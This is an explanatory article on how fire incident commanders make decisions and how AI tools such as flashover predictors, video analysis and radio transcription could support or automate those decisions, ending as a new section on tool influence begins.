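# Human command authority and AI decision support at fires

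## Who commands at a fire, and how does that person decide?

An incident commander is the person in overall charge of an emergency scene. At a fire, the commander sets the strategy, assigns the crews and is responsible for them until the incident ends or another officer takes over. Firefighters inside a burning building see little beyond the room they are in, so someone outside has to decide whether they go in, stay in or come out. Fire services give one person final decision authority, meaning the recognised right and duty to make the binding choice, whatever any adviser or machine recommends.

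A decision support system gathers, analyses or displays information, or recommends an action, for a person who decides. Systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) can now give a commander fire forecasts, video analysis, crew monitoring and tactical advice. Whether they help depends a good deal on how commanders already work without them.

### How command works

Fire services run incidents through an incident command system, a standard set of roles and procedures that sets out who gives orders to whom. In Britain this system is doctrine, according to *Fire and Rescue Manual Volume 2 Incident Command 3rd Edition* (2023), a 2008 text that the National Fire Chiefs Council hosts. The legal basis of command varies by country, but the way it works is fairly similar.

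Under the Wilmington Fire Department's *Incident Command and Operational Guidelines* (2019), from North Carolina, command begins with a radio message. An officer at a call with several units reports the conditions, declares a strategy and takes a command name from the location, such as "Market Street Command". The name stays the same when another officer takes command. The first commander may be the officer of a single crew, who commands while moving and working with that crew. If the fire grows, a chief officer takes over and runs the incident from a fixed command post. The handover has to happen at the scene.

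London Fire Brigade's *Command skills* (2022) says that the commander must lead the incident to a successful conclusion but cannot make every decision or supervise every detail, so large incidents have sectors, each with its own officer. Wilmington uses three levels. The commander is responsible for the strategy, officers in the middle supervise an area or a function such as ventilation, and crews carry out the tasks.

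The commander in overall charge of a large wildfire can still have limits set from above. Under *Incident Commander Complex*, the US National Wildfire Coordinating Group's job description for its most demanding incidents, the commander receives a delegation of authority or letter of expectation from an agency administrator, reports to that administrator and reviews the delegation every day.

### The decisions that carry the risk

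A few choices account for most of the danger. The most important is whether to fight the fire from inside the building (offensive operations) or from outside with crews withdrawn (defensive operations). Wilmington commanders announce this choice in their first radio report and confirm it at intervals.

In an offensive strategy, the commander sends in crews wearing breathing apparatus (SCBA in American sources), which supplies them with air in smoke. They may face flashover, the rapid change in which nearly everything combustible in a room ignites at once. The commander therefore has to keep judging whether to send in another crew, leave the present one inside or pull it out. A Mayday call, the radio message that a firefighter is lost, trapped or otherwise in immediate danger, can require that decision at any moment. When a Wilmington commander switches from an offensive to a defensive strategy,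 every crew leaves the hazard zone and a roll call confirms that nobody is missing.

Calling for more crews and evacuating occupants are slower measures, since neither has any effect for some minutes. Under NFCC's *Decision-making*, the national guidance for UK services, commanders should plan for the delay between requesting resources and their arrival. They should also be able to justify afterwards what they did and what they chose not to do.

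### Recognition before comparison

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) found that American fire officers rarely listed their options, scored each on several criteria and took the best, which is how textbook accounts of rational choice describe a decision.

Researchers working for the US Army Research Institute in 1985 interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' service, about 32 incidents, 29 of them fires. They looked for incidents that were unusual or had tested the officer's command. Each officer recounted the incident from beginning to end before the interviewers asked any questions. The interviewers then reconstructed the timeline and asked about every decision point, meaning a moment when the officer could have done something else.

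That produced 156 decision points. At 127 of them, about four in five, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar kind and acted without weighing an alternative. Officers deliberately compared options at 18 points (the same report's discussion gives 16) and had to construct a new option at 11. They estimated that they spent less than a minute on 78 per cent of the decisions. Most did not feel that they had been making decisions.

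From these accounts Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model, which runs like this:

1. The commander takes in cues such as smoke colour, heat and building type, and matches the scene to a prototype, a typical case distilled from many earlier fires.
2. The match brings expectations about what should happen next, and a queue of possible actions with the most typical one at the front.
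3. If there is time, the commander tests the first action, often by picturing a crew carrying it out.
4. If the action seems workable, the order goes out. If it nearly works, the commander modifies it. If it fails, the commander drops it and takes the next in the queue, so that no two options ever stand side by side.
5. Events then meet the expectations or break them, and a break makes the commander reassess the situation.

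One officer in the study had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, pictured fitting it, and saw that he would have to turn her over, which would endanger her and his crew. A standard rescue strap had the same problem. He tried to think of another way to rig the strap, gave up, and then remembered the ladder belt, which fastens from behind. All of this took less than a minute. The belt was workable but not very good, because it is made to fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats. The woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that a plain rope, which he hadn't thought of at the time, would have been better.

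In the best-known case in the report, an officer led his crew into a burning house and put water on what seemed to be the seat of the fire, at the rear. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot but was oddly quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that he was alerted by a mismatch among the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

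Recognizing a new pattern can also lead an officer to change the whole strategy. At an apartment building, an officer thought a fire in a laundry chute could be contained and sent a hose to the second floor. Then he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured the fire climbing the chute and spreading along the top corridor, so he called a second alarm for more crews and made search and rescue the main goal.

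This evidence comes directly from fire commanders, but it relies on their memory. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. They did not formally check whether separate coders would agree, and they did not judge whether the decisions were correct. They sensibly guarded against hearing what they hoped to hear by probing first for deliberate comparison and turning to other explanations only when they found none.

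Commanders also need relevant experience to recognise a situation. Eight of the 18 deliberate comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was outside the local officers' experience. The officers there often made decisions in consultation, over a period of hours.

### What the cameras recorded

With video, researchers rely less on commanders' memories. For *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (2015), Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 incident commanders from six UK services and recorded 33 real incidents, including house fires and road crashes. Within 24 hours, each commander watched the footage and explained their thinking. The researchers coded what they saw as situation assessment, plan formulation or plan execution, then calculated how often each followed the others. UK doctrine at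 the time assumed that commanders assess, then plan, then act.

In 27 of the 33 incidents, commanders went straight from first assessing the situation to acting. An average incident contained about 17 instances of carrying out actions and fewer than six of explicit planning. The same pattern appeared at low-risk incidents and at dangerous ones where there was time to spare, so time pressure alone is unlikely to explain it.

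The researchers also scored situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Just before planning or acting, commanders often showed that they were perceiving and understanding the situation, but seldom that they were anticipating what would follow. Experience made no measurable difference to whether they went straight from assessment to action. Once they had formed a plan, however, those who had been in the role longer were more likely to carry it out at once instead of going back for more information (a correlation of 0.38).

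Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not assess the quality of the decisions, so their study does not show that the scarcity of planning was a fault. UK guidance now sets out a four-stage decision control process. It allows for commanders going straight from assessment to action, and one of its stages is a quick mental check on the decision.

Whether commanders skip planning or do it too quickly for a camera to record depends partly on how planning is defined. Drummond, Bearman and colleagues take the second view in *The Handbook of Decision Making in Incident and Emergency Management*, part of the 2026 Australian national guidelines. In their model, a person orients to the situation, sets goals, forms plans and acts, reviewing throughout. Each step can come from slow analysis or instantly from memory. The decision occurs when the person commits to a plan.

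By this definition, a commander keeps making decisions after crews start work. Choosing an offensive attack is one decision. Choosing five minutes later to continue is another, because leaving a crew inside is as much the commander's decision as sending it in. If the plan no longer protects the crew, the commander may make a third decision, to go defensive.

The model draws on existing research in cognitive psychology, not on a new test on commanders, but it does show where fast decisions go wrong. An intuitive process runs to its end unless analysis interrupts it, and commanders are likely to skip that analysis when time is very short. Drummond and colleagues warn particularly about confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. A crew that mistakes a spot fire for the main fire may overlook reports about the fire's size and location that would reveal the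 error. They also warn about goal seduction, in which one aim crowds out the rest. Their example comes from outside the fire service. In 2006, two ski patrollers on Mammoth Mountain in the United States fell into a volcanic vent full of toxic gas, and a third died trying to rescue them.

### How much should one person decide?

Fire services disagree about how much the senior commander should direct. Dutch doctrine puts the highest operational commander in charge from the moment of the alarm, even before that officer reaches the scene, but practice is looser. In *Situational incident command in the Fire Service*, Hazebroek, van 't Padje and colleagues (2015) noted from reviews of large incidents that units had started attacks without instructions from the senior officer present.

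They then compared three ways of commanding in a virtual simulator. In the hierarchical type, orders come down the ranks. In the specialist type, expert knowledge strongly influences command. In the swarming type, crews largely manage themselves. Each group had eight crew commanders, two fire officers, a senior fire officer and a hazardous materials adviser. They tested each command type twice in each of three scenarios.

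In a scenario at a petrochemical plant handling ethylene oxide, only a specialist group fully understood the incident. Swarming did best in the most complex scenario, an explosion and fire with many casualties in a building that housed a drug laboratory, and the crews rescued every victim in time. The hierarchical and specialist groups tried to build an overview first, failed, and left units idle. Swarming also did best at a simple warehouse fire, where the researchers had expected hierarchy to do best, but that result is weak because the data were incomplete on one day and a system crashed on another.

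The study's evidence is limited because it ran each combination only twice and participants used a joystick rather than working at a real fire. Participants also rated the hierarchical and specialist types above swarming, even in the scenario where swarming had produced the better result. The study gives reason to doubt that tighter central control always helps at a large fire, but it does not establish which arrangement a service should adopt.

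### Why the commander knows so little

The groups that stalled were waiting for an overview, which is hard to get at a fire because smoke hides what the commander most needs to see. At a plastics factory fire described in the interviews by Klein and colleagues, an officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and watched for it to turn whitish, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the fire, but it did not. Firefighters on the roof then reported that it felt spongy. All roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, so he had to climb up and test it himself before concluding that the fire was larger than he had thought and probably right beneath them.

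Much of what a commander knows comes from short reports by people who each see only part of the incident. Wilmington crews report their conditions, actions and needs by radio, and the department keeps other traffic to a minimum so urgent messages can get through. London Fire Brigade compares the commander's mental picture to a jigsaw in which some pieces are direct observations and others are memories, assumptions or reports from other people. Stress and distraction make it harder to fit the pieces together. Drone footage is useful only if people at the scene can view it.

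The commander usually can't wait, either. An officer should complete the walk-round inspection that firefighters call size-up before acting, but the building may be lost in the meantime. One commander in the 1985 interviews went down alone to find a fire in a restaurant's lower basement because he thought it would be quicker than taking a hose crew. He then had to run back up several flights of stairs to fetch the crew.

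More information does not always help commanders. NFCC lists both too much and too little information as sources of uncertainty for them. M.J. van Duin, who reviewed the Dutch study, recalled an exercise at Schiphol airport in which commanders handled three or four radios at once while people around them were also talking to them. Hazebroek and colleagues cite, with little detail, an American experiment in which units with incomplete information outperformed units with detailed information because the latter lost time sorting through it.

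## What do AI tools tell a commander today?

Most of the AI in fire services today helps administrators with office work or wildfire agencies with finding new fires, rather than supporting the incident commander. Companies and researchers are also developing tools for commanders at building fires, including flashover warnings and video analysis, but these are mostly prototypes. Their published error rates come largely from simulated fires, and several tools have no published error rate.

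### Who already uses AI

The Center for Public Safety Excellence (CPSE), an American body that accredits fire departments, surveyed fire chiefs and other key personnel about AI in July 2025. It sends such surveys to accredited departments and holders of its chief fire officer credential. The questions covered current uses of AI, comfort with it, concerns, future plans and whether the department had a formal AI policy.

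Many of these departments already use AI for administrative work but are more cautious about it in training and operations, according to FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights*. CPSE's announcement of the results gives no sample size or percentages, so it doesn't show how many departments have an AI policy. CPSE advises departments to write one and to begin piloting operational uses where the risk is low. In a later survey from early 2026, CPSE cautioned that it does not intend its surveys to represent the whole fire service. Leaders of accredited departments may well be keener on new methods than most fire service leaders.

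Fire services also use some AI that no one at the fire chose. Firehouse's *AI for Today’s Fire Service* gives two examples: traffic modelling by New York City's fire department with New York University, and an AI call centre in Copenhagen. Tools like these can affect how soon crews set out and arrive, but they give the commander no information about the building.

### Flashover warnings

A reliable warning of flashover would help a commander decide whether to leave a crew inside. Firefighters now rely on signs such as rollover, in which flames spread across the ceiling outside the burning room. Smoke often hides these signs from the crew, and a commander in the street sees even less.

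Yun, Bustos and Lu (2018), researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tried to predict flashover from a firefighter's body-camera video. In *Predicting Rapid Fire Growth (Flashover) Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, they used a neural network to bring out very dark fire and smoke in the colour footage, then tracked how the area of each changed. In preliminary tests, they predicted a flashover as early as 55 seconds ahead. That is a best case from a small set of training videos, and it doesn't show how often the method would miss a flashover or raise a false alarm.

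The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University have worked mainly with heat detectors in the building. Most detectors work only up to about 150 °C, but flashover typically begins at around 600 °C, so the detector in the burning room usually fails before the danger is greatest. NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* describes a model, P-Flash, that compensates for the failed detector by using the temperature trend up to the moment of failure and readings from detectors that still work in other rooms.

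A model of this kind has to be trained on thousands of fires, far more than anyone could afford to burn. For *Predicting Flashover Occurrence Using Surrogate Temperature Data*, Fu, Tam and colleagues therefore simulated 5,041 fires in a one-storey, three-bedroom house. The program they used, CFAST, splits the air in each room into a hot upper layer and a cooler lower one and calculates how each changes. The researchers varied the room where the fire started, the chair or mattress that burned, and which doors and windows were open. They deleted each detector's readings from the moment the detector reached 250 °C.

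P-Flash uses temperature records from all the rooms to give a yes or no answer on whether flashover will occur within the next 30 seconds or, in another version, the next 60. It learns how much weight to give each detector. For a kitchen fire, it relies mostly on the detectors in the dining room and living room next door. For a fire in one of the bedrooms, it gives very little weight to the kitchen and dining room detectors.

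Fu and colleagues tested the 60-second version on simulated fires not used to train it, with equal numbers of moments that preceded a flashover and moments that did not. It was right 86 per cent of the time. In 100 such moments, it would correctly predict about 45 of the 50 flashovers, miss five and raise eight false alarms. At a real fire, most moments do not precede a flashover, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

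The first test on real fires went worse. The safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories had burned rooms in a house with the same layout 13 times. Fu and colleagues ran the 30-second version of P-Flash on those temperature records:

- In living room fires, it recognised 80 per cent of flashovers 15 seconds ahead and 60 per cent 30 seconds ahead.
- In kitchen fires, it recognised all of them at both times.
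- In bedroom fires, it recognised a quarter at 15 seconds and none at 30.

The researchers attribute the bedroom failures to the data used in the simulations. Laboratories usually measure how furniture burns in open spaces, where the heat can escape. In a small room, the trapped heat makes furniture burn faster. Temperatures in the real fires rose nearly twice as fast as in the training data. The exact percentages mean little because there were only four bedroom fires. Still, a model that fails in closed bedrooms is a serious problem for crews who search them for sleeping occupants.

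The next version, P-Flashv2, did better on the same 13 fires. In *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, Tam, Fu and colleagues simulated 110,000 fires, about 26,000 of which reached flashover conditions. They also used a stricter detector limit of 150 °C. The 30-second version got 43 of its 52 predictions right on the real fires. Tam and colleagues also report that two of the four kitchen fires never reached flashover, so the earlier model's perfect kitchen score is based on very few cases.

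Both versions cover a single house layout, and a commander rarely knows the floor plan. *A spatial temporal graph neural network model for predicting flashover* (Tam, Fu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with FlashNet, which represents a building as a network of connected rooms. According to NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters*, the researchers simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 types of home. FlashNet beat five other models at predicting flashover and missed the fewest flashovers. It had not been tested in a real fire when NIST published the article in 2022.

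| Model | Simulated fires | Layouts | Detector limit | Accuracy, simulated fires | Accuracy, real fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Flash | 5,041 | One house | 250 °C | 82% (30 s), 86% (60 s) | About 75% (30 s) |
| P-Flashv2 | 110,000 | Same house | 150 °C | 88% (30 s), 90% (60 s) | 83% (30 s), 86% (60 s) |
| FlashNet | Over 41,000 | 17 home types | 150 °C | Up to 92% (30 s) | No test by 2022 |

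Even a correct warning gives a crew little time. Fu and colleagues estimate that firefighters crawling beneath the heat need about ten seconds to cover three metres. In 30 seconds they could cover about nine metres, but the commander needs some of that time to read the warning, decide and radio the order. A warning sent straight to the crew, perhaps on the handheld devices NIST's researchers have in mind, would save some of those seconds, but the commander would no longer be the first to judge it.

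The models also need data from heat detectors in the building. These detectors are common in commercial buildings, but the models were trained on houses, where people can install them alongside smoke alarms but often do not. The detectors would also have to send their readings to the fire crew. Tam told Federal News Network that his team planned to connect the model to a building's fire alarm control unit and test it in full-scale fires, for which they would first have to build the houses. Fire Engineering's *NIST Researchers Develop AI Tool to Predict Flashover* reports that he described the model as a proof of concept.

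Later work has concentrated on training models with less data and on making that data more realistic. *Real-time Forecast of Compartment Fire and Flashover based on Deep Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used networked sensors and scale modelling to forecast fires as they developed. *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adapted an existing model to new floor plans with much less data than training a new one would need. That would help a service that wanted to cover its own housing stock, but the shortage of data from real fires still limits progress. *Building Fire Hazard Predictions Using Machine Learning* (Fu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) lists this shortage and the difficulty of validating models among the field's main challenges.

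*Machine Learning Based Forecasting for Building Fires* (Tam, Fang and Ding, 2026) still describes the work as a series of research efforts. Its topics include a recommendation system, which would take the research from warning of a hazard towards advising on a response. All the accuracy figures above measure only the models' performance, not whether an incident commander would notice a warning in time, believe it or act on it sensibly.

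### Video and resource advice in Rotterdam

The Rotterdam-Rijnmond safety region in the Netherlands is developing a broader system called AIDA (AI-based Decision Aid). The region's fire service already receives drone video, body-camera video and building data, but these arrive unanalysed on separate screens that somebody has to keep watching. *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, by Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, describes two planned modules.

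One video-analysis module would find people in the footage, classify them as firefighters, ambulance personnel or civilians, and summarise how their number and position had changed. In the researchers' example, a drone films a large fire in an industrial building where some employees are missing. An officer asks for a summary of the last few minutes, sees that it includes several civilians, and passes the information on.

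This could save the commander a lot of time watching screens. Its usefulness depends on how many people it misses, particularly in smoke, at a distance or under a roof. Mioch and colleagues give no error rates, so an empty summary could mean that nobody is there or that the software missed someone. Fire service staff who discussed the plan worried that viewers would look only for people and overlook everything else in the picture.

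The other module predicts what resources an incident will need. It looks for patterns in the records of past incidents, including the address, the type of incident and the vehicles and specialists that officers requested. It combines these patterns with details of the current incident and other data, such as the land registry, and recommends what to send. In the example, a building in the centre of Rotterdam is on fire and the standard procedure sends two vehicles, but AIDA predicts that one will be enough.

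The records may not be a good guide to what a fire needs, because they show what officers asked for, which could reflect habit, caution or what was available that day. If officers usually requested too much, the module may learn to do the same. If it learns to send less, a wrong prediction delays the response, because the missing crew has to travel after someone discovers the mistake. Comparing the module's advice with past requests alone would not show whether the advice is good, since every past misjudgement would count as a correct answer.

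Neither module would normally send its output directly to the commander. The region expects to create a new post, the Officer Digital Intelligence, to monitor the data and the AI outputs and pass on what the dispatcher and the commander need, though both would still have access to all the data. The new post should reduce the information overload that can stall a commander, but the commander would rely more on another person's judgement of which evidence matters. A bad summary could come from either the software or the officer.

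When Mioch and colleagues presented this work in 2024, AIDA's developers had a first prototype for detecting people at long range, but the system's functions were not yet settled.

### Air supply and crew location

A commander with a crew inside a building needs to know where the firefighters are and how long their air will last. Overhead video can pick out firefighters in the open, but it can't follow them indoors. For these crews, a fire service such as Wilmington's depends on radio reports and, when it withdraws everyone, a roll call.

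NIST's *Artificial Intelligence in the Fire Service* considers how AI could improve equipment that firefighters already carry, including thermal imaging cameras and breathing apparatus monitors. A pressure gauge shows how much air is left. To convert that into minutes, software has to estimate how fast the firefighter will use the air, which changes when they climb stairs or drag a casualty. The commander needs the estimate for the journey out, which may be harder work than the journey in.

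NIST identifies poor data, ageing sensors and models that adapt unpredictably as risks, which could do more harm in an air forecast than in most office software. If a worn sensor reads too high, the commander may leave a crew inside when it should be on its way out. A model that changes as it learns is hard to certify because the version in use may behave differently from the one that passed the test. NIST's report discusses how to introduce such equipment responsibly and calls for standards, but it is not evidence that AI air forecasts are accurate enough for a commander to rely on.

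Researchers have also used heart rate variability and movement to classify how stressed firefighters felt, in a pilot study cited by Mioch and colleagues. A stress reading is harder for a commander to use than an air reading, because nearly everyone in a burning building is under stress and the reading alone does not show whether someone needs to leave.

### Radio traffic as text

A written transcript of radio traffic would let commanders check messages they missed. The best recent figures for such a tool come from one used for wildfire alerts by people who are not commanders.

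Watch Duty is a non-profit American app that warns the public about wildfires. Its volunteer reporters, many of them active or retired firefighters and dispatchers, listen to up to 20 radio feeds each, verify what they hear and send alerts. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes how Google staff worked with the organisation for six months and used more than 20,000 hours of old recordings to build a transcription tool. The tool, now in service, converts speech from noisy analogue radio to searchable text and flags possible new fires in less than 30 seconds, in areas that had no other automated detection.

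Google measures accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On poor-quality audio, the rate fell from 38 per cent to 22.34 per cent. A 20-word message would still contain between four and five errors on average, compared with seven or eight before. Google also reports that the share of reporters satisfied with their transcription tools rose from 35.3 to 92.3 per cent. These are Google's own results for a project that it staffed, with a partner that it funds.

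The tool handles about 400 feeds and transcribes over 200 hours of speech a day, more than the volunteers could follow by ear. When the Railroad Fire started one night in July 2026 in Washington State, the tool flagged the first dispatch message. Reporters then verified the fire and sent Watch Duty's first overnight critical alert.

Errors matter less in this job than they would in command. A reporter needs to notice that a message may concern a new fire and can then check it, so a transcript with several wrong words can still be useful. A commander may need the one word the software got wrong, such as a floor number or the name of the crew calling a Mayday. Word error rate gives that mistake the same weight as a missing "the". For use in command, developers would need to measure how often the tool misses urgent messages or attributes them to the wrong crew.

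### Wildfire forecasts

AI is more established in wildfire response than at building fires. Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response*, from September 2026, reports that agencies in the western United States use AI with cameras, satellites and weather prediction to detect fires and deploy crews sooner. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, said AI also helps staff separate real signals from noise in satellite data.

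The clearest numbers are for detection. In a single year, the University of California San Diego's ALERTCalifornia network detected 1,668 fires, 636 of them (38 per cent) before any emergency call, according to FireRescue1's *Artificial Intelligence* page. These figures do not include false alarms or fires that the network missed, so they do not give an error rate. Early detection helps a commander because crews may reach a fire while it is still small, but it does not show where the fire will go next.

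Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues are developing a method that predicts how several wildfires could develop over two weeks under different levels of firefighting. A mathematical model then recommends how to divide the available crews among the fires. The work is still research and had not been peer-reviewed when Axios reported on it.

Its recommendations would go to the officials who divide crews among fires. The commander of any one fire would get more or fewer crews as a result. The best choice for the region could leave that commander short of crews, and the commander might not know which forecast it was based on.

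A wildfire can change a lot in two weeks, and the most destructive fires are the hardest to predict. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has warned that limited data on rare events can weaken forecasts of extreme wildfires, and that inaccurate AI information could endanger lives and property. Local facts can also be missing. Fallon gives the example of a road where residents have no cars and will need help to evacuate. Without that information, a commander might make a poor decision even if the fire forecast is right.

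### Assistants for the command post

The most ambitious proposals would combine several of these functions in one assistant. In *AI on the fireground with HEN Technologies*, Sethi and Saylors (2026) argue for AI agents that support the commander throughout an incident. This is a vendor's proposal, and the article reports no trial.

An AI agent would start when a dispatcher sends crews to a fire, or when the incident becomes complex enough. It would take in radio traffic, video, temperatures, and water pressure and flow from sensors in pumps and nozzles. It could transcribe the radio traffic, search building data and look for footage of the fire on social media. The commander would see an electronic command board that updates itself and shows an alert when a critical timer runs down or new information arrives.

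Sethi and Saylors illustrate the benefit with the fire at One Meridian Plaza, a high-rise where crews could not get enough water pressure from their hoses and lost time working out why. Sethi and Saylors blame a pressure-reducing valve in the building. They argue that software monitoring both pump pressure and nozzle flow could have traced the problem to the building's own water pipes and suggested another outlet sooner.

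The reasoning is plausible, since good pressure at the pump and poor flow at the nozzle narrow down the fault. But Sethi and Saylors already know what went wrong. An agent at a new fire would have to pick the right explanation from several, including a kinked hose, a closed valve or a broken sensor. It would also need equipment that most crews lack, as they acknowledge when they call for a new generation of connected nozzles, pump panels and command boards.

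Combining functions can also spread errors. If the transcription turns "third floor" into "first floor", the command board may show a crew two floors below its real position, with no sign that the original message was noisy. A timer is a safer place to start because the software only has to count from a known moment, and the commander can check it against a watch.

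## Where does support end and automation begin?

When a timer on a command board runs out and flashes, the commander still has to decide what to do. If the timer sounds the evacuation signal instead, the software has ordered the withdrawal. A vendor could call either version decision support, but the first is augmentation and the second is automation. In augmentation, a machine improves what a person perceives or understands and leaves the choice to that person. In automation, the machine does a task that a person would otherwise do, including choosing or acting.

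### Four stages, each with its own level

Engineers used to describe automation on a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 version has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the levels but divided the work into four stages, and a designer can automate each stage to a different level.

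| Stage | Lower level of automation | Higher level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An officer steers a drone and picks what to film | The drone picks its own route and sends the footage |
| Analysing information | A screen plots the temperature in each room | Software forecasts flashover within 30 seconds |
| Selecting a decision | Software lists several possible actions | Software settles on withdrawal |
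| Carrying out the decision | The commander gives the order by radio | Software sounds the evacuation signal |

The middle levels of the ten-level scale matter most for command. At level four, the computer suggests one action. At level five, it carries out that action if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time, and at level seven, it acts and then informs the person.

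A product's name is a poor guide to its level of automation. *FAR* (Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging) proposes a firefighting "assistant" robot that would detect hazards, track personnel, support decisions automatically and help coordinate teams, which covers at least three of the stages. *A Bounded Coordination-Support Capability for Multi-Party Settings* (Grünert, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) describes a much narrower Swiss tool that monitors the state of tasks during fire command. This monitoring is analysis, and it can be wrong even though the tool gives no orders.

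The model is a general theory of automation and wasn't developed from fires. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. But Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the stages still help to show what changes when a fire service raises the level of automation.

### One flashover warning, five settings

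Suppose a crew is searching a house six metres from the door when a tool forecasts flashover in 30 seconds. At the crawling speed that Fu and colleagues estimated, three metres in ten seconds, the crew needs 20 seconds to get out, so it has to start moving within ten seconds. Assuming a radio order takes five seconds to give and understand, the commander has five seconds to notice the forecast and decide. Real crews may be slower.

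1. **The tool shows temperatures.** The commander decides everything, including whether the figures mean flashover. There is no machine judgement to disagree with, but five seconds is very little time to interpret a set of readings.
2. **The tool shows the forecast.** The software has done the analysis and the commander decides what to do about it. There are five seconds to disagree. If the commander is looking elsewhere, the crew stays inside.
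3. **The tool recommends withdrawal.** The commander still decides, in the same five seconds, but now needs a reason to turn the advice down.
4. **The tool sounds the evacuation signal unless the commander cancels it.** The software selects the decision and the commander has a veto. With a five-second countdown, the crew gets out with five seconds to spare. A ten-second countdown would double the time to disagree and leave the crew no margin at all.
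5. **The tool sounds the signal without asking.** The software selects and acts, which gives the crew ten seconds to spare. The commander has no time to disagree beforehand and can only countermand a withdrawal that has already begun.

One simple way to separate these settings is by what happens if the commander does nothing. The crew stays where it is in the first three settings and leaves in the last two. By this test, support ends between the recommendation and the countdown, although a tool that recommends an action has already done part of the choosing.

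The time available to decide equals the length of the warning minus the time the crew needs to crawl to the exit. A crew nine metres inside needs all 30 seconds to get out, so even an automatic signal would barely be in time, and the commander would have no time to veto it. With a 60-second warning, a crew six metres inside could wait 40 seconds before moving, and the commander would have about 35 of those seconds to think. Short warnings therefore give designers a reason to automate whether or not the software judges better than the commander.

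The commander may well have good reasons to disagree. A hose team may have just knocked the fire down, which heat detectors would register late. The searchers may have shut a door between themselves and the flames. Or they may have radioed that they can hear a child, which heat detectors would not register at all.

False alarms also matter much more once the signal is automatic, because a commander can ignore a false forecast but a crew that hears the evacuation signal has to leave. Suppose the 60-second version of P-Flash had the same error rates at real fires as in simulation, missing 10 per cent of flashovers and giving a false alarm at 16 per cent of other moments. If one moment in 20 preceded a flashover, the tool would give 45 correct warnings and 152 false ones in 1,000 moments, so roughly three in four signals would pull a crew out unnecessarily. The one-in-20 figure is only an assumption,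 and the proportion of false alarms would be higher if flashovers were rarer.

Reducing automation when something breaks is harder than it sounds. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) requires that people and AI be able to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that a person can intervene in detail. At the fire in the example, the system would go from sending the signal automatically to displaying temperatures. The commander would then have to decide with less information than before, and perhaps within a few seconds.

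The countdown also changes the commander's job from giving orders to watching for bad ones. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), which is about controlling machines rather than fighting fires, warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would weaken the veto further.

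### The automation that fire services already accept

Firefighters have relied on automatic devices for decades, and some of these devices act without human approval. A sprinkler opens when heat breaks a glass bulb or melts a link in its head. It crudely detects a fire and begins to suppress it before the first crew leaves the station. This puts it at or near the top of the ten-level scale of automation.

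Breathing apparatus has a low-air alarm that sounds when cylinder pressure falls to a set point. The alarm automates only the warning, since the firefighter and crew still have to leave. A motionless-firefighter alarm automates more. If the wearer stops moving, typically for around 20 seconds, the device gives a preliminary warning. If the wearer still doesn't move, it sounds a loud alarm so that others can find them.

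That is a countdown with a veto, like the fourth flashover setting, and hardly anyone objects to it. The one person who knows for certain whether the alarm is false holds the veto and can use it by shaking their body. In the flashover example, the commander holds the veto but can't see the room, and a wrong cancellation could kill the crew.

Preset dispatch assignments automate a decision in another way. Officers decide in advance how many vehicles to send to each type of call, and the dispatch system applies the rule when a call comes in. In Rotterdam, for example, the standard for a building fire is two vehicles. The commander can ask for more crews or send some back.

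These devices are acceptable even though they are automatic, for several reasons. Each follows a fixed rule that people can inspect and test before the fire. The sprinkler and both alarms respond to something that is already happening, such as heat or falling pressure, and don't forecast anything. Their mistakes are mostly unnecessary activations, which cause water damage or take a crew away from its station for a while. This is usually less harmful than having no water or no crew when they are needed.

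An automatic evacuation signal based on a flashover model has few of these advantages. The model acts on a forecast, its rule is a set of learned weights, and it is inaccurate in some rooms. A false signal can make a crew abandon someone it was about to reach. These objections would matter less if the model predicted flashover accurately in every room and gave a longer warning, but the models described so far do not.

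An old alarm connected to a new system can take on a new role without becoming more automated. FireRescue1 describes a system from the manufacturer MSA that sends data from firefighters' life-support equipment to command in real time. A low-air alarm that used to alert a firefighter to leave can then also alert the commander to send a relief crew. An automated system could use the same data to order the withdrawal itself, and the fire service would then have to revisit all the questions about thresholds and false alarms.

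### How a tool steers a decision it does not make

Testing what happens when the commander does nothing misses some of a tool's influence, because a commander can make every decision and still choose only from the options the software shows.

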